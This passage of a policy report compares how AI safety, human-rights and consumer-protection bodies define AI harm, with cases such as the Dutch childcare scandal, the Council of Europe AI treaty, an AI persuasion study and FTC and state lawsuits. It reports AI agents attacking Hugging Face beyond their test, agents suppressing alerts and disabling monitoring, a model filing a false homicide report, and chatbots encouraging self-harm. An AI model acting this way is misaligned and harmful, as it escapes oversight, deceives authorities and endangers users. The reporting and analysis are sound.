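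The 2025 glossary defined the safety of an AI system as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this is closer to reliability, which you can measure in a single component. Like Habli, he thinks safety also depends on how people use the component, and he adds that it depends on their training and the rules they work under.

He gives examples in which the reliability of a component doesn't determine safety. A face-recognition program that rarely makes a mistake can be a very effective tool for persecuting a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet planes fly safely because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. The housing-benefits chatbot is a similar case. If a caseworker phones everyone it says is ineligible, its 2 per cent error rate will do little damage. If nobody phones, halving the rate won't help the people who still get a wrong answer.

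Dobbe also dislikes the phrase "unintended harm", because it isn't clear whose intentions count. A patient may not know that chatbots invent facts, but the developers do, so they can foresee the harm. He thinks the companies that build or deploy the system should then be responsible. He also complains that the writers never explained how they chose their list of risks, a point that has more force now that the list is shorter.

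He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that a simpler system would be better for many critical tasks. This is good advice for a hospital buying software, but it's less convincing about misuse. If a model gives a novice workable instructions for making a pathogen, that's alarming whatever product someone later builds on it, and a laboratory can find this out before release. Testing a model on its own can therefore show that it's dangerous, even though it can't prove that the model will be safe in use.

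The 2026 edition in effect partly answers Dobbe's argument. The final chapter in 2025 dealt with "technical approaches to risk management". The 2026 chapter drops "technical" from its title and discusses companies' incentives to keep information secret and prioritize speed, as well as ways for society to absorb the failures that safeguards don't catch. The Report now considers more kinds of remedies, though it covers fewer kinds of harm. Dobbe is among the informal reviewers, and Shalaleh Rismani, who has written with him about finding hazards in whole systems, is one of the core writers. None of this shows that the team accepts Dobbe's larger argument.

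### China's definition

China's government uses a much longer list. A national standards committee issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework separates risks inherent in the technology, such as bias, leaked data and decisions that nobody can explain, from risks that arise when people apply it. The second group includes cyberattacks, crime, help with weapons, "information cocoons" that narrow what people see, a widening gap between those who have AI and those who don't, and possible loss of control over AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the committee did not have to choose between the two terms disputed in London.

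The framework covers almost everything the summits named at one time or another. It also includes "ideological security", which in China means protecting the ruling party's ideas from challenge. A dissident who uses a chatbot to write a pamphlet could therefore count as a safety problem under the framework. A human-rights body would be more worried about whoever stopped her, and Vance would presumably call stopping her censorship. A long list of harms can therefore be used to protect the public or to shield the government from public challenge, depending on who decides what the list includes.

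### What the United Nations took on

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. It is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it. Governments and others can discuss the findings at the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

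The dialogue's agenda combines most of what the summits had taken up separately. It includes safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, human oversight, the social and linguistic effects of AI, and the gap in capacity between rich and poor countries. Every member state can take part, including the many that were not represented at Bletchley. But the panel had published nothing by February 2026, when Bengio's team left coverage of the broader harms to it. The previous year's edition of the team's report was then still the latest international scientific review of bias in general-purpose AI.

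The General Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI, so even the broadest of these international efforts leaves out AI that armies use to choose targets.

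## What do human-rights and democracy bodies count as harm?

A human-rights body counts something as harm when it interferes with a legally protected right without adequate justification. In Europe, much of the relevant law comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects rights including privacy, free expression and a fair trial. The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Democracy bodies use some of the same law, but they often protect a process, such as an election, where no single person is the victim.

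### A person with a claim

Rights reasoning starts with a particular person who says that someone has wronged her. A few rights, such as the right not to suffer torture, allow no exceptions. Privacy and free expression allow some, so a court asks whether the law clearly permitted the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, whether it was necessary or something less intrusive would have worked, and whether the burden on the person was proportionate to the benefit. If the state fails any of these tests, it has violated the right and owes the person a remedy.

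Ed Bridges, a British civil-liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after its facial recognition cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff when he was there. The software compared each face with a watchlist and quickly deleted the ones that didn't match. In 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that this was proportionate, since the benefit to policing was real and the intrusion on Bridges was slight. Bridges still won, because the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

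Bridges had also argued that the court should count the intrusion on everyone else in the crowd. The judges refused, because they thought a negligible intrusion doesn't carry more weight when many people experience it. Their reasoning differs from the engineers' formula for risk, in which a thousand small harms can outweigh a large one.

A low probability of error doesn't rule out a human-rights harm either. The invented housing chatbot gave wrong answers only 2 per cent of the time, but if the office treated the woman who lost four months of support worse because of her language, the low error rate is no defence.

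Rights law is weaker when a harm is in the future and threatens everybody equally, because it's unclear who should bring the claim. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had breached the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change. But it rejected the claims of four elderly women and accepted only the claim of the association they belonged to. So rights law can deal with a danger that affects a whole population, though the judges could rely on decades of climate science. A lawyer who asked a court to stop a company from building a superintelligent machine would have much less evidence.

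### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model used citizenship as one input and gave higher risk scores to applicants who weren't Dutch citizens. An official then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, with no information from the model about why they had scored high.

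The score only determined who got a closer look. Most of the damage came afterwards, from the law and how officials applied it. If they found a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, they could demand the whole year's benefit back, and many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The authority also refused normal payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. Going to court seldom helped, because the highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

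When a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, the usual estimate was about 26,000 affected parents. Nearly 70,000 people later applied for compensation, and the government has recognised well over 35,000 of them as victims. These figures cover the entire scandal, which began years before the model was introduced, and include parents whom officials investigated for other reasons, such as all using the same childminding agency. They therefore greatly overstate the number of people harmed by an algorithm, for which nobody has a reliable figure.

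The government promised each victim at least €30,000, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Parents who had lost more had to go through a slower process, and many waited years for a decision. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million, but the money went from one part of the state to another and did not help the parents.

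A more accurate model would have spared some innocent families an investigation, but it wouldn't have changed how much the families still investigated owed over a missing signature. A rights lawyer would object separately to the nationality input, the unexplained score, the size of the debts and the useless appeals, because fixing any one of them would have left the other three in place.

### A treaty that isn't in force

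In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It covers an AI system's whole life, from design to decommissioning, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Countries that join must protect equality, privacy and human dignity, make someone accountable for harm, and give people a way to complain. They must also make sure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* adds that the treaty's transparency duties include identifying AI-generated content to users.

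The treaty also takes risk into account by letting governments adjust their measures to how severe and how likely a harm is, as Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* explains. Its main obligation is to "adopt or maintain measures", a phrase quoted in Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Because of the word "maintain", a government can argue that its existing privacy and equality laws are enough.

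The treaty has large exemptions. Countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although their other human-rights obligations still bind them. If a security service used secret software to choose whom to watch, the people it chose would have to rely on older law. The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all. It also exempts research on systems that nobody can use yet, unless the testing could interfere with rights or democracy.

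The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government must "address" the risks but can choose how, and it formally declares its choice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three such declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to private companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". A company that sells the same hiring software in all three places could therefore have different duties in each.

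By 23 October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament approved the ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May.

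The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member state, so its ratification doesn't count toward those three, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately. In practice, entry into force depends on ratification by countries such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) offers some reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a vote in parliament, legal checks and new domestic rules, while signing is quick and good for a government's reputation. Governments may also be wary of the treaty's Conference of the Parties, which would interpret the text and monitor what members do, though it couldn't punish anyone. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio discusses, calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning law that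 is binding in form but so far works mostly as a signal. Signing has some legal effect, since a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before ratifying, but a parent in the position of the Dutch families couldn't use that obligation to get her money back.

### How to assess a system for its effect on rights

The Council of Europe also has a method for finding such problems before anyone uses a system, a risk and impact assessment "for human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (HUDERIA). The Council's AI committee adopted it in November 2024, but no country or company has to use it.

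The method has four main parts. Assessors first establish what the system is for, where people will use it, who it could harm, and whether AI is a sensible choice. They then consult the people it will affect. Next they rate each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would reach, whether it is reversible, and how likely it is. Finally they plan their response, and they should try to avoid a harm before they consider reducing it or compensating people. They repeat the exercise when the system or its setting changes.

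Likelihood is still one of the ratings, so the method still uses risk reasoning. But considering whether a harm is reversible separates mistakes that an error rate counts equally. A wrong weather forecast usually stops mattering by the next day, while a family that loses its home over a false debt may not recover even after an apology.

Assessors using this method on the Dutch model would have had to explain why it needed data on people's nationality. If they had talked to parents, they might also have learned that a small mistake could trigger a huge debt. But the tax authority might not have listened. The organisation that wants the system usually runs the assessment, and the method gives outsiders no power to stop the system.

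### What the British committee wants

Britain has signed the treaty but not ratified it. In a report published on 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights urged the government to set a timetable for ratification. It also concluded that British law is inadequate for dealing with AI.

The Committee's report concentrates on three kinds of harm, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). The first is discrimination, which can come from biased data or from how developers build and use a system. The second is the loss of privacy, including the risk that someone combines anonymous datasets and identifies the people in them. The third is the lack of an effective remedy, because people often don't know that AI played a part in a decision or can't find out enough to challenge it. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026),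 in *AI & Human Rights*, mention an example from the report in which an employer uses AI to monitor staff and disciplines someone without proper evidence.

British law mostly applies to whoever uses an AI system, not to its developer. The Human Rights Act applies only to public authorities, and the Equality Act doesn't cover dealings between businesses, according to Mondaq's account of the report. If a council bought software that wrongly gave disabled applicants low priority for housing, the applicants could challenge the council but might have no claim against the company that trained the software, even if only the company could have found the fault.

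The Joint Committee on Human Rights therefore wants an AI Bill that covers everyone from the developer to the final user. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* proposes stricter duties for riskier systems and would require developers to get approval before anyone uses the riskiest ones. The law would ban some uses outright, such as subliminal techniques and inappropriate profiling. The Committee also says that having a "human in the loop" isn't meaningful human involvement on its own. The Dutch scandal supports this, since an official looked at the high-scoring applications but couldn't see the reasons for the scores.

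A single independent body would enforce all of this. It could test systems, keep them off the market or withdraw them, and punish companies that broke its codes of practice. It could also order a remedy in an individual case without the person having to pay to go to court. At present, people can get compensation from a court only if they can afford to sue. The Committee also wants to require developers to submit powerful models to the AI Security Institute, which now depends on developers' consent.

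Some existing regulators are less enthusiastic. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces privacy law, told the Committee that the problems in its area weren't "insurmountable under the current legislation". Regulators who gave evidence in February wanted closer cooperation and more money, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). At least 13 regulators already deal with AI in some way. Ludlam and colleagues warn that a single body covering every sector might not understand hospitals or law firms well enough.

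These are good arguments for keeping the specialists and giving any new body enough staff. But more cooperation among 13 regulators wouldn't help if none of them has the power to test a model before its release. The Committee's case is strongest on pre-release testing and the lack of an affordable remedy.

### A rights committee worries about superintelligence

The Committee's proposed bans seem to go well beyond the usual concerns of a human-rights body. According to Mondaq, they would also cover the development of very powerful AI, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, "which may have the capacity to evade effective human control". The Committee would hold a public consultation before settling the details.

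It's unclear how firm this proposal is. Mondaq's phrase could mean a ban on all such systems, on the assumption that any of them might escape control, or only on those that developers can't show to be controllable. The second would allow much more research. The Committee's own press release names several practices to ban but doesn't mention superintelligence, so this evidently wasn't the proposal the Committee most wanted newspapers to report.

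Alton (2025) wrote in *joint committee on human rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* that he had quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on existential threats while chairing the inquiry. The Committee welcomed Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, to one hearing and asked what AI would mean "for the human race". Its witnesses also included a research director from LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, and executives from Google, Meta and Microsoft. The finished report cites the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions.

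Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Committee, has introduced a separate bill to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the bill was written by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns about "extinction risk". Private members' bills like this one rarely become law.

At least one human-rights body now treats extinction as part of its work. This is a fairly natural extension, because the right to life is a human right and people who have lost control of their government's machines can't enforce their other rights. The Committee's older concerns of equality, privacy and remedies still take up most of its proposals, and the same oversight body would deal with both these and extinction risk.

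The government's first response was mostly about security rather than human rights. A spokesperson said that Britain has the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. That offers some reassurance about dangerous models, but an institute that tests for cyberattacks can't help a worker find out why software marked her as lazy. Sobel accused ministers of lacking urgency and said a wait-and-see approach would mean noticing the risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

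The government's formal reply was due by 14 November 2026, but an article by Ludlam and colleagues dated 17 November describes the reply as still to come.

### Who protects an election?

Democratic harm is harder to fit into this way of thinking. If thousands of fake accounts make a fringe candidate look popular, they damage the election, but no individual voter has much of a claim, because each may have seen only a few misleading videos.

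The EU's Digital Services Act deals with this by placing duties on the companies that run the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess what the Act calls "systemic risks", a third official meaning of that phrase. These include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, and any actual or foreseeable negative effect on "civic discourse and electoral processes". The companies must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, such as changing how they recommend posts, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their global turnover.

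The European Commission can investigate a platform over risks to an election without proof that the platform affected the result. In December 2024 it opened an investigation into TikTok over Romania's presidential election, just after the country's constitutional court had annulled the first round. Romanian intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign for the first round's surprise winner but didn't establish how many votes it had changed. The Commission could still examine whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced the risk. A court that required an identifiable victim and a measured loss would have found it much harder to take up the case.

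But the duty has a gap, because the Act's rules for platforms don't cover private messages, and AI is most persuasive in private conversations.

### How persuasive is AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

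The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the issues and prepare for weeks. The best persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
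| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them. They matched it only when the researchers made it write about 50 words at a time and wait about a minute and a half before each reply. Without those limits, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly.

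The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The total number of claims predicted how much people's views changed better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

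In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. So the effect isn't limited to what people say in surveys, at least when the stakes are very low.

None of this shows that AI can swing an election. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with policies, and people who come to view a policy more favorably may still vote for their usual party. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

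Reaching voters is probably the bigger obstacle. The participants were paid to hold conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, which most voters wouldn't do for a political campaign. If a campaign held such conversations with one voter in a hundred, with the same effect as in the experiments, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points on the 100-point scale. After several months, the shift would shrink to about 0.02 points. A campaign that talked to people in the last week of a very close race might still find that worthwhile, and millions of people already talk to chatbots about politics without being paid. If both sides used AI, their efforts might partly cancel out.

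It isn't clear that persuasion on its own is a harm. Free expression includes the freedom to change people's minds, and a voter who reads 37 true claims and reconsiders her view of a tax has lost nothing. She would have a stronger complaint if the claims were false or if a foreign government was secretly behind them. Labelling the messages as machine-generated would uphold her right to know she's talking to a machine, as intended under the Framework Convention, but research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite hasn't found that such labels make messages less persuasive.

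They also worry about who controls the technology. Rich campaigns might get the best models, though cheap access could equally help a small charity compete with a large one. Developers might also decide which positions their models will argue for. A company that quietly made its chatbot argue better for one party than another could affect an election without any false statements, and individual voters would have little basis for a lawsuit.

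## What do consumer-protection authorities count as harm?

Consumer law covers how companies treat the people who use their products, so a customer who bought a chatbot on a false promise has an easier complaint than a voter does. In the United States, the main enforcers are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general, who are the states' chief legal officers. They can act against AI companies under laws much older than chatbots.

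### Unfair or deceptive

US federal law bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under FTC policy, distress alone ordinarily doesn't count as substantial injury, but a small harm to a great many people can. The British judges in the Bridges case, by contrast, held that a small intrusion doesn't become more serious because it affects many people.

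From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint of December 2023, the company put many poor-quality pictures on its watchlist and never checked the software's accuracy. Staff who received a false match followed innocent customers, searched them or accused them in front of their families. They searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

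The FTC argued that the searches and accusations were a substantial injury, that customers couldn't avoid it because Rite Aid hadn't told them about the software, and that catching some shoplifters didn't make up for it. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, so no court ruled on them. It agreed to stop using facial recognition for five years and to delete the pictures and any software built from them.

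A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer and is material, meaning likely to affect what the customer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98 per cent accuracy when independent testing on general text had found 53 per cent, barely better than chance. Customers buy such a tool for its accuracy, so the claim was likely to affect their choice. Workado agreed to stop making claims it couldn't support.

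In the Workado case, the injured party was the customer who paid for the tool. If a teacher had relied on the tool and wrongly accused a student of cheating, the student would have suffered more, but the FTC didn't need to show that kind of harm to make its case.

Neither company paid a fine for its use or marketing of AI. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of this law, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way of getting refunds. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation if a company later breaks an order.

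### The FTC's inquiries

The FTC can also investigate before it accuses anyone. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies evaluate the chatbots' safety and limit children's use of them (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the commissioners approved the inquiry unanimously and stressed that they also wanted to support American leadership in AI.

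These orders were for a study, which the FTC describes as a way to understand business practices and inform later action. Companies have to answer the orders, even though nobody has accused them of wrongdoing.

The same power covers harms that have little to do with physical safety. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies to explain within 45 days how they use personal data to set consumer prices and gig workers' pay, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026). The FTC complained that its 2024 study had questioned only consultancies and so "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions".

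On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide probe into the dangers AI companies' technology poses to consumers. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, called it the first official American regulatory action on rogue AI agents. The official said the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was already worried about the companies before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code, but that the attack made the matter more urgent.

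Two weeks later, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Unlike the 2025 orders, such demands help the government gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, but an FTC spokesperson wouldn't give details (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

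In early November, the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). In one of the incidents behind the probe, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide.

It isn't obvious how these incidents count as consumer harm, because the FTC would have to show an injury to consumers and the best-known victim, Hugging Face, is a company. The FTC could argue that the attack endangered Hugging Face's users, or try to show that OpenAI or Anthropic misled customers about safety. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is at least considering the second argument, which wouldn't depend on anyone having lost money because of a rogue agent.

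Ferguson also disputes the idea that the agents were rogue. According to Infobae, he thinks the logs are evidence that the systems were following instructions, and he has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test hack someone. OpenAI says agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. Both could be partly right, since OpenAI asked its agents to attack targets in a test but didn't ask them to attack Hugging Face. Ferguson's description matters more for liability, because a company is easier to hold responsible if it set the agent a task than if the agent acted on plans of its own.

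### Two California laws

In autumn 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI laws within about two weeks of each other. SB 243 deals with companion chatbots and SB 53 with catastrophic risk. The table describes the versions he signed.

| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that offer chatbots able to meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with most duties falling on those with annual revenue above $500 million |
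| Harm | Suicide and self-harm, sexual material shown to children, and people mistaking a machine for a human | Help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control |
| Threshold | One injured person can sue | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
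| Main duties | Publish and follow a protocol for users who mention suicide, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that they're talking to a machine | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report on new models, tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers |
| Who can enforce it | The injured person, for a court order and at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general, for up to $1 million per violation |

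OpenAI easily exceeds the revenue threshold in SB 53. ChatGPT probably also counts as a companion chatbot, because it can chat like a friend and remember earlier conversations. OpenAI could argue, though, that it sells a general assistant.

If both laws apply, some of the company's staff must make sure that a 15-year-old who mentions suicide gets the number of a crisis line, while others must explain how the company would find out if the same model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the company did the first task badly and the second perfectly, the teenager's parents might have a claim under SB 243, but the state officials who read the company's catastrophe plan would have no reason to notice a problem.

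The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit either law well. It didn't involve a companion chatbot, and it isn't known to have injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. Even SB 53's duty to report incidents covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

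When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026, he relied on more general law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports two grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something everybody shares, such as public safety, so Bonta doesn't need to show that a customer was injured. The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices, so he could in principle use it to allege a breach of SB 53, but CBS News doesn't report such a claim.

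Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also cites OpenAI's own report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. He wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he also wants a judge to order monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

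OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The two sides disagree about whether the company was careless and whether it told the truth about its precautions. OpenAI doesn't dispute that its agents carried out the attack.

In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta sets aside "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blames a culture that puts growth before safety. Like Ferguson, he treats the incident as something a company did. Whether or not people fear human extinction, they could agree with him that a laboratory should contain its test agents properly.

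### The states and the families

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. Eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. California and Oregon, whose attorneys general are Democrats, sued in November.

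The eight lawsuits are weaker evidence than eight separate investigations would be, because the states coordinated, used the same counsel and filed complaints with long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

The states are making a fairly ordinary legal claim that OpenAI broke consumer law by presenting ChatGPT as safe and properly tested when it wasn't. They want penalties and orders against misleading claims, and some want the company to delete personal information they say it collected unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

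But the harms in the complaints range much more widely. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Idaho's lawyers, who put "lost loved ones" and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in the same sentence. They don't need to prove the threat to civilization to win under consumer law, and it's hard to see how they could. Still, the language of catastrophe has reached state courts through lawsuits that are mostly about teenagers and a chatbot.

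OpenAI says it has built protections for young people and will keep improving them. Fortune points out that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the newer version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the newer version's protections didn't work as intended. This supports the states' doubts but doesn't show whether OpenAI broke the law earlier.

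Oregon's $2 billion suit also accuses OpenAI of lying to parents about how safe ChatGPT is, according to *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns* (Konnath, 2026). The states still have to prove these allegations.

Families have also sued, and parents in a wrongful-death case have to show that the product contributed to their child's death. That is harder to prove than misleading claims by OpenAI, which can be enough for a state to win.

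Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that one of the company's chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The decision mattered to later families because the company had hoped to end the case on free-speech grounds. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death, and the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

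The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, argued that he had misused the product, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that number is right, it suggests both that the safeguard worked as designed and that OpenAI's system had more than 100 signs that something was badly wrong.

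OpenAI faced dozens of private suits by October 2026. Mint cautions that the wrongful-death allegations alone don't establish that the company is liable.

### One scandal, many regulators

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X discovered they could ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women to show them in underwear or tiny bikinis. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

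Several authorities opened proceedings within weeks, each with its own question.

| Authority | Opened in 2026 | Law | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | 12 January | Online Safety Act | Did X protect people from illegal images? |
| California's attorney general | 14 January | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair competition | Did xAI help people make and spread them? |
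| European Commission | 26 January | Digital Services Act | Did X assess the risks before it added Grok's features? |
| Britain's Information Commissioner | 3 February | Data protection law | Did the companies use people's personal data lawfully? |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | 17 February | The EU's data protection law | Did X lawfully process the data of people in Europe? |

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris office as part of a criminal investigation that also covered other matters.

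The company changed the product before any of the five authorities finished its investigation. It first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which a British government spokesperson called insulting to victims. In mid-January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Two days after opening his investigation, Bonta sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. At the end of February, none of the five investigations had led to a fine. Publicity and the threat of a ban seem to have worked faster than the legal process, although their effects are hard to separate because they all happened in the same fortnight.

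Ordinary consumer law fits this episode badly because a woman whose picture a stranger has altered may never have used Grok, and nobody sold her anything or made her a promise. Data protection law fits better because her face is her personal data whether or not she is a customer. A law written for such images fits better still, such as the Take It Down Act in the United States. It requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces it. But the removal requirement took effect only in May 2026, four months after the scandal.

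Overlapping laws still left some gaps. Ofcom said it couldn't investigate how xAI's standalone Grok service created images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover every kind of chatbot.

### Is case by case good enough?

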